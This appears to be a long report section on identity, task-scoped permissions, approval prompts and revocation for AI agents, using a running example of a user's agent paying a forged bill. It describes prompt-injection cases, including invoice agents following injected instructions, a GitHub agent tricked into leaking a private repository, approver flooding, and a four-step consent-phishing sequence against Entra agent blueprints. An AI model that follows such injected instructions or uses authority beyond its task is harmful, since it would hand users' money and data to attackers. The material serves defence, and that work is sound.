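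*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises companies to give each agent rights of its own, separate from those it borrows from a user. It recommends delegation over impersonation for anything beyond simple operations, and checking permissions at every handoff and again at the final service to prevent confused-deputy attacks. NIST has also begun work on agent identity, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April that its concept paper named five areas of focus without explaining how to implement anything.

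| Work | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Tokens that identify both user and agent | Finished standard since 2020 |
| SPIFFE | Short-lived identities for running programs | Available and in production use |
| Kasselman and colleagues | A framework for applying WIMSE and OAuth to agents | Draft that the WIMSE group has adopted |
| Ni and Liu | Separate agent identities using WIMSE | Individual draft, due to expire September 1, 2026 |
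| McGuinness | A consistent format for actor claims | Individual draft, due to expire November 1, 2026 |
| South | A survey of current methods and open problems | Whitepaper, October 2025 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Advice for companies running agents | Guidance approved in March 2026 |
| NIST | A concept paper, and a standards initiative begun in February 2026 | No implementation guidance as of April 2026 |

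A bank could therefore issue Dana's agent a token with an actor claim today, using a finished standard. There is still no settled way to do this consistently for long chains of agents, especially when they belong to different companies.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

When one agent passes work to another, it should pass on only the authority the work needs, a practice engineers call attenuation. With token exchange, an agent has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token at each handoff. South notes that this keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but adds delay.

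Macaroons, a kind of token that dates from 2014, let the holder do the narrowing without contacting the issuer. Suppose the bank creates a macaroon for payments from Dana's account. It keeps a secret key k and computes

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier).

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Someone who has the code and the message cannot practically recover the key. Dana's main agent receives the identifier and s₀. Before passing the macaroon on, it adds two conditions:

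s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "pay only the supplier")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most $150").

The payment agent gets the identifier, both conditions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add a third condition in the same way. To remove the $150 limit, it would need s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂. The bank knows k, so it can repeat the calculation, confirm that nobody has removed a condition, and check that the payment meets all the conditions.

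If a forged bill then fools the payment agent, the agent still can't pay anyone except the supplier. But as with a payment mandate, if the bill fools the main agent first, the attacker's account could end up in the condition. The main agent also keeps s₀, so its authority is as broad as before.

Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret key, and anyone with the key can forge one. That is acceptable if only the bank checks them, but not if several companies must. Biscuits, a newer design, use public-key signatures instead, so a company can check a token without being able to forge one.

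### Whether agents need a new protocol

Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, argues in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that agents mostly do not need new identity standards. He says that OAuth already covers both agents acting for a user and agents acting on their own, that token exchange can narrow authority at each handoff, and that SCIM, another existing standard, can register and remove agents. The identity industry has spent twenty years strengthening such systems, and he would add a new mechanism only as a last resort. Kasselman and colleagues and the Coalition for Secure AI also favor building on existing standards.

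Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a new Agent Identity Protocol because he thinks OAuth cannot carry shrinking authority through a chain of agents across organizations. He has three objections:

- Each organization needs its own authorization server, and one organization cannot verify another's tokens unless they have arranged it in advance.
- Token exchange leaves no record of the original chain.
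- Only the authorization server can narrow a token, not the agent holding it.

For delegation chains, AIP uses Biscuit tokens with extra rules. The person or system starting the task signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handoffs. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the same or narrower permissions and a description of the purpose. Verification fails if a block would widen the permissions. The last agent can add a record of the result and the cost.

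In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Two of the six kinds of attack, exceeding the permitted number of handoffs and evading the audit record, were caught only by its chained tokens. In a trial with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time. The design seems practical, but its inventor ran these tests.

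The second objection is overstated, since RFC 8693 can record earlier actors inside the token. A weaker version is correct, because the standard does not say how to preserve and verify that record and bars services from using it to refuse a request. The third objection is accurate, but South describes revocation as largely unsolved for tokens that can be narrowed without a central server. There is no clear mechanism for notifying everyone further down the chain that the user has withdrawn permission.

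The first objection is the strongest, and Kalyanasundaram partly concedes it. Where two organizations share no identity provider, he would have agents carry portable credentials that the other side can check for itself. Prakash calls AIP complementary to OAuth, which would still authenticate the connection. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether to extend existing systems to support cross-company chains, and less about what those chains need.

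AIP lets an agent's public key serve as its identity, so a bank could verify that the same key signed two requests. But the bank would still need some reason to believe that an honest company controls the key, and a new token format would not provide one.

None of this affects Dana much while she uses one agent with one bank. The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) says that existing standards can secure many such simple cases and that the difficulty lies in chains that cross organizations. Dana's more immediate obstacle is that the bank may not issue tokens that identify the agent.

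### A genuine agent can still be deceived

Like key binding, an actor claim shows the bank where a request came from, but not whether an attacker influenced it. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an invoice agent that uses a shared technical account and follows injected instructions to change suppliers' records and start fraudulent payments. If the agent had its own identity, the company could suspend it without interrupting the other programs on that account. But if the agent had permission to make the payments, they would still go through before it was suspended.

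For sensitive tasks, the Coalition also recommends attestation, in which the agent proves that it is running the approved code and model. Attestation would detect a secretly replaced model but not a forged electricity bill, which changes only the model's input.

Separate identities limit the damage a deceived agent can do only if they come with narrower permissions. An agent with its own identity and all of Dana's rights can still spend her $8,000. Its separate identity does, however, let the bank give it fewer rights than she has, including permissions limited to a single task.

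### BluePhishing and the risks of the identity system

Attackers can also abuse an identity system for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in a company's directory, the system that records who and what may use its resources. Each agent is based on a blueprint, a template that sets its permissions. Proofpoint, which sells email and account security, described in *BluePhishing* (November 2026) how an outsider could use a blueprint to get in.

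Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, a Russian-language news report, gives the sequence:

1. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own Microsoft cloud and specifies permissions for its agents to inherit.
2. The attacker sends someone at the target company a link to Microsoft's real consent screen.
3. If that person agrees, Entra adds an object representing the blueprint to the company's directory and automatically lets it create agents.
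4. The attacker uses the blueprint's own secret to create an agent inside the company's directory and obtain an access token for it.

The attacker also needs the company's cloud identifier and details of an employee to list as responsible for the agent. Proofpoint says attackers can find such identifiers without a break-in. One consent could allow up to 250 agent identities. An administrator can approve access for the whole organization, while an ordinary employee can delegate only their own access.

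BluePhishing deceives a person, not an agent, and does not require a stolen password. Domain matching would not help because the consent page is genuine. The resulting agents would also be genuine, so the directory would identify their accounts correctly even though nobody at the company had meant to admit them.

The company can control the original consent, but it cannot withdraw the blueprint's permission to create agents. In Proofpoint's tests, permissions that agents inherited for acting on a user's behalf did not appear in Entra or in Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to query it. The researchers used inherited permissions to read information about the company's users and groups. They reported no real attacks, and advised companies to restrict consent to outside blueprints and check their logs for newly created agents.

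Other researchers had already found weaknesses in the same system. In April, Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) reported that an administrator role meant only for managing agents could be used to take over the accounts of non-agent software.

Blueprints also concentrate risk. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the credentials while each agent's identity holds the permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) found that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can gain access to all its agents, including those in other companies' directories. A week later, Datadog demonstrated such an attack on a privileged agent through an outside supplier's blueprint. A company that buys an agent from a supplier depends on the supplier to protect the blueprint, much as Drift's customers depended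 on Salesloft to protect their tokens.

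## Tests of permissions limited to the task

A bank that can tell Dana's agent from Dana could also limit the agent to what her current task requires. If she asks the agent to pay a $120 bill, the bank would accept that payment and nothing else, even if a forged email had fooled the model. In this approach, called task-scoped authorization, ordinary code outside the model decides what to allow.

### Turning a request into permitted operations

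Sharma and colleagues call their replacement for OAuth scopes PAuth. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, provided the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles the request as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. Because of the signature, the agent cannot alter the text unnoticed.
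2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program. It sees only the request and descriptions of the available tools, so an attacker's email cannot reach it.
3. Ordinary code reduces the program to rules for the calls Chase should expect. Here the rule allows one quarter of the balance Citi reports, paid to the Citi card, if that balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi answers $1,200 and signs the figure together with a record of how it was produced.
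5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

If an injected instruction leads the agent to request $301 or choose another recipient, the call does not match the rule, and Chase asks the user about that payment.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of them adapted from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, travel, Slack and office software. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition, and PAuth stopped them all. When the requests gave every detail, PAuth let all 100 tasks through without prompting the user. With the original wording, it let 71 through. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service involved has to pay for its own translation.

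Here, "stopped" means that the service asked the user, so the perfect score depends on the user giving the right answer. The researchers wrote the detailed versions of the requests themselves and concede that the benchmark tasks were favorable. Services would have to adopt the system or sit behind a proxy that enforces it. Each service would also see the full text of the user's request, so Dana's bank would learn what else she had asked her agent to do.

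### Forbidding combinations of permitted actions

An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and identified limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unresolved gaps. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a way to fill this gap.

At the start of a session, software outside the model creates a signed record of the task's purpose, the resources and types of action it may involve, the combinations that are forbidden, and budgets for such things as irreversible actions. Every tool call then passes through a gateway, which lets it proceed only if it passes six checks:

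- The agent has a verified identity.
- The action is within the permitted scope and budget, and does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
- The request belongs to this session and this version of the rules.
- A high-impact action has a one-time approval for exactly that action.
- The gateway can write the action to its log.
- The action fits the declared purpose.

For the fourth check, the gateway computes an impact score

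I = w₁R + w₂B + w₃S,

where R measures how irreversible the action is, B its blast radius and S the sensitivity of the data, each from 0 to 1. The weights w and the threshold for requiring approval are the deploying organization's choice.

The gateway keeps the history of actions itself, so a deceived agent cannot erase it. If reading confidential data and sending email outside the company are a forbidden pair, the gateway refuses whichever comes second. Muruaga proves that this prevents every prohibited outcome that needs two or more actions, as long as the gateway checks actions one at a time and forbids at least one pair of actions necessary for each outcome. The system can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to a new file and sending that file to a colleague.

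Muruaga tested the rules on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. In the AgentDojo tests, he inserted the attacker's tool call straight into the agent's work to simulate a model that had been completely deceived.

| Attack | Success without the rules | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
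| AgentDojo: sending out data or money | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zero success rates depend heavily on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeeded. The history also covers only one session, so an agent could read a document in one session and send it out in the next. This gap is serious for an assistant like a Dot, which keeps working between conversations.

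The rules also made the agent complete fewer legitimate tasks. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated user approved those actions. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with the simulated approvals. The checks added little delay, with 99% taking at most 0.24 milliseconds, not counting the model or the network.

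### Rules that change during a task

*Progent* (2025) describes a system whose rules can restrict a tool's arguments, such as a message's recipient, and can change as the agent works. A language model proposes each change, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether it narrows or widens the rules. Narrower rules take effect automatically, but wider ones need approval, so an attacker who fools the language model still cannot gain more permissions without it. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

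According to Muruaga, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks to 1.0% with automatically written rules and to 0% with handwritten rules. In his own test of an earlier version with handwritten rules, no attack succeeded. Under attack, that version completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, about the same as his own system. His test is useful confirmation because he has a competing system, but the version he tested predates the check on wider rules.

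### Vague requests and information found midway

AgentDojo makes all three systems look better than they would in ordinary use. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan midway, according to *AgentDyn* (2026). *Trident* (2026) uses a different criterion and counts 20 tasks in which the plan depends on data the agent finds. A system can therefore do well on AgentDojo by settling the plan before the agent reads anything. *Trident* introduces a benchmark of 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on the content that carries the attack.

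People also leave out details. One AgentDojo request was to "check and update" next month's rent payment, without the new amount. Sharma and colleagues had to add $1,200 to the request before PAuth could approve the change without asking. In Muruaga's system, somebody has to declare the task's purpose in a form the gateway can apply. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the models that some coding agents use to check each action. According to its title, the checks improved when researchers stated the permitted scope instead of leaving the model to infer it. But the user or someone else still has to write that statement.

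Even when a rule is correct, its limits can be lost before they reach the service that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a general credential for sending mail, the mail service will accept a message to Bob, because it never received the limit.

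An agent that finds Alice's address in a trusted directory is filling in a detail the user left open, but copying Bob as well because of an instruction in a document would require new authority. Zhou and Zhang argue that a system should record where information came from and which decisions each source may influence. PAuth is stricter about text that a model has to interpret. It treats the result as unpredictable, so it asks the user about any call that uses that result.

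Sometimes an agent finds a credential during its task. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to rent a computer for a read-only job. The agent rents from the right supplier at the right price, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining anything new until software has established what it can do and separately approved its release. Both work for Accentrust, the company behind OpenPort. In the main test, their prototype accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but they had prepared the sequences themselves. The prototype would also need to recognize a credential wherever it appeared. The cloud keys that Varonis' agent found were in the text of old emails, where a system that watches for new accounts and computers might miss them.

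### Harm within the task

The 60.4% of direct-harm attacks that got past Muruaga's rules each needed only one action of a permitted type. His system does not check details such as the payee or the amount, and he says a separate mechanism must do that. On AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 successful attacks got through for the same reason. They used the same type of action as the user's own task, usually creating a calendar event.

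PAuth and Progent can check such details, but only against a value that someone has supplied. If the user's request doesn't specify the payee, the rule has no value to check the payee against.

### The case against asking the user

An approval prompt avoids having to predict what a task will need, because the user decides on each action as it comes up. Most products in the earlier demonstrations had some form of approval, and attackers sometimes got past it.

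The main objection is consent fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine request of the session. The second reviewer may approve a malicious request out of habit. This comparison comes from a model of human attention, not an experiment, but there is some evidence from real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

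The best evidence of habituation comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the programmers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer detailed comments. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not simply become more lenient in general. They may have had good reason to trust the agents more. Reviewing code also takes longer than answering a prompt, so the size of the effect may be different for payments.

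Some developers are moving away from permission prompts. In recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a second model normally reviews actions in place of the user, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How well people judge the prompts

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. When a model handled the actions it considered safe and passed on the rest, the approval rate was 46.1%.

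A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

The group with the most prompts made the fewest mistakes, whereas consent fatigue would have the opposite effect. But 18 decisions in about 11 minutes are too few to tire anyone. Some of the "mistakes" were things a traveler might want, such as $12 travel insurance, so these rates may overstate how often people would approve an obvious theft.

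The information shown in the prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. An injected note leads the agent to put the full invoice data in the file, but the final request, to send that file to the auditor, looks normal.

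| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

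More information clearly helped. The benefit of the statement in the last row is less certain, because the difference from the row above could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and people would probably be less alert at home, where attacks are rare.

### Rare, specific prompts outside the agent's reach

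Defenders of approval prompts reply that most are badly designed. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval is useful only if a deceived agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. European rules already require something similar for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the approval.

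Researchers built a gateway that writes the approval card from the actual tool call instead of the agent's description, as AP2's trusted surface does for purchases. The user approves with a passkey on a phone, and the gateway carries out only the call it stored. When a simulated user compared the card with the task, the success rate of attacks that relied on a false description fell from 54% to 3%. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks without the card and 98% with it, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. A flaw in the test materials caused most of those refusals.

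No people took part, so these results show that the card contains the right information but not whether users will read it. The second device added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. Flooding the simulated human approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time, despite limits on the number of requests.

Prompts therefore have to be rare as well as accurate. Task-scoped rules can help by settling the routine actions, so the user has to judge only the exceptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that time and fatigue affected how closely people watched their agents. It recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests that companies check whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping in proposals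 with serious errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The system blocks these proposals before they can do any harm.

### Dana's forged bill under both methods

Suppose Dana tells her agent to pay this month's electricity bill, but the bill is forged and lists the usual $120 with the attacker's account number. Muruaga's rules alone would not stop the payment. They could forbid combining reading mail with paying money, but his system lifts such a restriction when the declared task needs both actions, as this one does. If the impact score is high enough, the gateway will ask Dana for approval.

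PAuth would also ask her for approval, because a model had to read the payee's account number from an email. An approval card would show her the same facts. As with a detailed OAuth request, the only sign of fraud would be an account number she has probably never memorized.

The result is different if she fixes the payee in advance. She could ask the agent to pay $120 to the account that received her last electricity payment. In simplified form, her bank's rule would be:

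```
let last = latest payment with the subject "Electricity"
assert last exists
allow transfer(last.recipient, 120.00)
```

The bank takes the recipient from its own records, so the forged bill cannot change who gets paid. Sharma and colleagues use this method for a refund, where the bank lets the agent return $10 only to the account that sent it.

| What the forged message causes | PAuth | Muruaga's rules | Approval card |
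|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to a stranger | The bank questions the payment | Allowed, unless its impact requires approval | Dana would probably notice the amount |
| Bank statements forwarded to a stranger | The mail service questions the message | Refused, if the combination is on the list | Dana may notice the unknown address |
| $120 to the attacker, payee taken from the email | The bank asks Dana to confirm the attacker's account | Allowed, unless its impact requires approval | Dana may well approve |
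| $120 to the attacker, payee fixed in advance | The account does not match, so the bank questions the payment | Needs a separate check of the payee | The card can warn that the account has changed |

In the last case, a cautious bank could refuse the payment instead of asking Dana. She would at least learn from PAuth's question that the account differs from the one she specified, which is much easier to judge than an unfamiliar number alone.

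The method assumes that Dana's last payment went to the real supplier. It also blocks a genuine bill if the supplier has changed banks. A forged bill may claim the same change, so Dana should confirm it by calling the phone number on an old bill.

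## Revoking a compromised agent's access and reconstructing what it did

Some deceptions will get past every check, so Dana may discover that her agent has been working for an attacker. She then has to end the access and find out how the agent used it. Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. It works differently for each form of authority and usually leaves some access in place.

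### Cancelling each form of authority

Changing a password stops new logins with the old one, but it may not end sessions that are already open. OAuth tokens can remain valid too, although Google revokes refresh tokens for Gmail when the password changes. Dana also has to change the password wherever she reused it and keep the new one out of any vault the agent can still open.

A website ends a session by deleting its record of the session token. Clearing the cookies in the agent's browser removes only the agent's copy of the token, so a thief with another copy can keep using the session. The password still works after the session ends, so the agent can log back in if a credential broker still has permission to fill it in.

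*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard procedure for cancelling OAuth tokens. The agent's software sends the token to the authorization server, which cancels it. Servers must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens, so an access token can keep working after the refresh token it came from is cancelled. Cancelling only the access token may be worse, because the server is allowed to leave the refresh token active, and anyone who holds the refresh token can immediately get a new access token.

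The server's reply doesn't prove success either. The server returns the same code for a token that was never valid, so someone who submits the wrong string in a hurry gets no warning. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the procedure mainly for cleaning up after a user logs out or uninstalls an app, and they say it is not a general defense against theft. After a compromise, Dana should withdraw the agent's access on the service's own account page instead of relying on the agent's software.

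Many access tokens are hard to revoke because they are self-contained. The service checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it can't detect that a token has been revoked. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015; RFC 7662) describes a live check, in which the service sends the token to the authorization server to find out whether it is still active. A service may reuse the answer for a while to save time. If Dana's bank reuses answers for five minutes, a revoked token could work for up to five more minutes. Highly sensitive systems can check every time, but this increases network traffic.

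A signing key works until whoever checks the signatures stops accepting it. Dana can tell her wallet's contract to revoke the agent's limited key, but the blockchain may process a payment the agent has already signed before it processes her instruction. If the agent has the raw key to an ordinary blockchain account, nobody can revoke it, so she would have to move the money to another account.

| Form | How Dana revokes it | What may still work |
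|---|---|---|
| Stored password | Changes it | Open sessions, OAuth tokens, and the old password at other sites |
| Session token | Logs out on all devices | The stored password, and sessions at other sites that she opened through this account |
| OAuth token | Withdraws the agent's access | Access tokens already issued, until they expire |
| Signing key | Removes it from the wallet's contract | Payments already signed |

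### Work the agent has already handed over

Suppose the agent schedules a payment for Friday and Dana revokes its token on Wednesday. The bank checked the token when it accepted the instruction and may not check again, so the money could still leave on Friday. She has to cancel the payment separately.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an agent's action is carried out even though the user has cancelled the task, the agent's program has exited and the server has revoked its token. This happens because a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program there acts on it. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing work between agents, both treat cancellation as a request, so a successful reply does not mean that the work has stopped.

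Their remedy is to block the withdrawn authority at each service that could still complete an action. The system reports that revocation is complete only when every one of these services has accounted for its pending work. If one doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", however long the system has waited. In a small simulation, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that only stopped issuing new authority. Adding the block prevented the action in two other runs. The researchers wrote these tests themselves. The method also cannot cover a service that provides no way to block or query pending work.

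### How one service warns another

If Dana signed in to a shop with her Google account, ending her Google session may leave the shop's session open. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one service warn others in such cases. The sender, called a transmitter, issues signed messages to receivers that have agreed to take them. Receivers can have the messages delivered or collect them from the transmitter.

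Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of message for this framework. One reports that a session has ended, another that someone has added, changed or removed a credential, and another that the risk attached to a user or device has changed. A simplified message to the shop might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://accounts.example",
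  "aud": "https://shop.example",
  "sub_id": {"format": "opaque", "id": "session-4821"},
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {"event_timestamp": 1796471990}
  }
}
```

This identifies one session, so the shop can end it without closing Dana's account. None of the eight types is specific to agents. If the agent has its own session, a message can identify that session, but if the agent shares Dana's, the shop has to log her out too.

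The standards are finished, but adoption is at an early stage. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) and a companion standard for account changes, and named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (OpenID Foundation, 2025) reports a test of eight implementations the following month. Two came from SGNL, whose chief technology officer led the standards' development. Google, Jamf and Omnissa passed only as transmitters, so the test did not show that their products could act on other companies' warnings.

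A separate profile would set the minimum features products need to work together. It was due for a vote this autumn, but according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided on September 15 to revise it and restart the review. Most companies in the test sell identity or device management to employers. Dana's bank and her electricity supplier might not take part.

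### When a warning arrives and nothing happens

A receiver can accept a warning and still fail to act on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The transmitter queues a signed message.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that controls the agent's tools blocks the agent.
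6. No further action by the agent takes effect during a set period.

One test sent real CAEP messages to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every message, but its gateways still let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the test. The result was the same in 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines.

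The researchers had fixed in advance which calls went to which gateway, so the 50% failure rate doesn't measure how often such failures happen in practice. The experiment shows that a transmitter cannot determine from an acknowledgment whether access has ended. The researchers repeated the experiment with a live agent working on ten file and database tasks. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls that the agent made afterward. When the fault was present, they allowed 344 calls, and the agent made 145 changes. A company that revokes an agent's token would be wise to try the old token on each service and confirm that the service refuses it.

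### Revocation across chains of agents

Suppose Dana's inbox agent and calendar agent have each authorized the same payment agent, and she withdraws the inbox agent's delegation. If the system cuts off every agent further down the chain, the payment agent also loses the authority it got from the calendar agent. A system that cuts off only agents within one company may miss an agent elsewhere that depended on the withdrawn delegation.

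Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorizes. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the user. Withdrawing delegation e should therefore cut off

T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e),

where reach is the set of agents that some path leads to. These are exactly the agents whose every path ran through e.

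The calculation has to consider all withdrawals made together. Suppose Dana withdraws both delegations to the payment agent. Withdrawing only one would not cut the agent off, because the other would still authorize it, so software that evaluates each withdrawal separately and combines the results would leave the agent active.

In 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agent software, cutting off everything downstream wrongly revoked 320 shared agents that still had a valid delegation path. The exact method kept all 320, but it could be too lenient after a deception. If the forged bill has already reached the payment agent, that agent can keep working under the calendar agent's delegation with the attacker's account number in its context. Dana should then suspend the payment agent, regardless of who else has authorized it.

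### How long the exposure lasts

The length of an exposure can be written as

T = D + min(R, L).

D is the time from the deception to its detection. R is the time from detection until services refuse the token, and L is how long the token would have remained valid after detection if it had not been revoked. If the attacker performs r actions an hour for T hours, the total is rT actions.

Suppose the attacker takes ten actions an hour through Dana's agent. When Dana notices, she withdraws the agent's access, which stops it from renewing its token, but the service takes 24 hours to register that the current token has been revoked. The table compares a one-hour access token that the agent's software renews automatically with one that lasts 90 days. It assumes the one-hour token has a full hour left when Dana withdraws access.

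| Time to detect | One-hour token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 241 hours, 2,410 actions | 264 hours, 2,640 actions |
| 1 day | 25 hours, 250 actions | 48 hours, 480 actions |
| 1 hour | 2 hours, 20 actions | 25 hours, 250 actions |

The shorter token ends access 23 hours sooner in every row, which prevents 230 actions. Detecting the deception after one day instead of ten prevents 2,160 actions with either token. Detection time matters more whenever it is much longer than the delay that follows, and it often is, because a deceived agent's requests look normal. The token's lifetime matters more only when detection takes about an hour.

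The formula assumes that the attacker still has access when the misuse is detected. A thief who copied only the one-hour token and cannot renew it loses access within the hour, after at most ten actions, even if nobody notices. With the 90-day token, the same thief could perform up to 21,600 actions. Short lifetimes therefore protect well against disclosure of an access token but poorly against misuse in place. The number of actions is also an incomplete measure of harm, because a single payment could take Dana's $8,000 in the first minute.

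### Catching a compromise sooner

Detecting and responding to incidents involving agents seems to take hours or even days, according to a survey that Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

Decoys can shorten the time it takes to revoke a compromised agent. A company plants a fake credential that no legitimate task requires and revokes any agent that tries to use it. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested this with a group of agents attacking a gateway. Three agents tried to use the fake credential, and the gateway revoked them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving it. The gateway then denied their next 58 requests while the other agents kept working. It could block only those three because each agent had its own signed identity.

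Three agents are a small sample, and the attackers were not very capable. All 90 of their attempts to export data went to an address that did not exist, so the defense was only partly responsible for preventing theft. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. Decoys also don't help against an agent that misuses only its own credentials, as Dana's agent would if it paid a forged bill, because that agent never touches a decoy.

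### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking a credential stops its future use but does not undo what the agent has already done, including changes that give the attacker a way back in.

| What the attacker did through the agent | Why it survives | What Dana has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Copied her mail or bank statements | The attacker has the copy | Replace any password or key the copy contains |
| Completed a payment | The money has left her account | Dispute it, or ask the recipient to return it |
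| Added a mail-forwarding rule | The mail service runs the rule without the agent | Find the rule and delete it |
| Changed a recovery address or phone number | The account trusts the new details | Restore her own details |
| Added a collaborator to a file or repository | The collaborator logs in separately | Remove the collaborator |
| Created a new credential | It does not depend on the old one | Check every key, passkey and connected app |

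GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes two demonstrations by researchers. In July, Noma Labs tricked an agent on GitHub into posting part of a private repository as a public comment. Nobody had stolen a credential, and revoking the agent's access would not have made the text private again. In June, Wiz Research showed that a malicious project could use Amazon's coding assistant to reach a developer's live cloud credentials. With enough permissions, an attacker could have used them to create new access keys that would keep working after the developer replaced the old ones.

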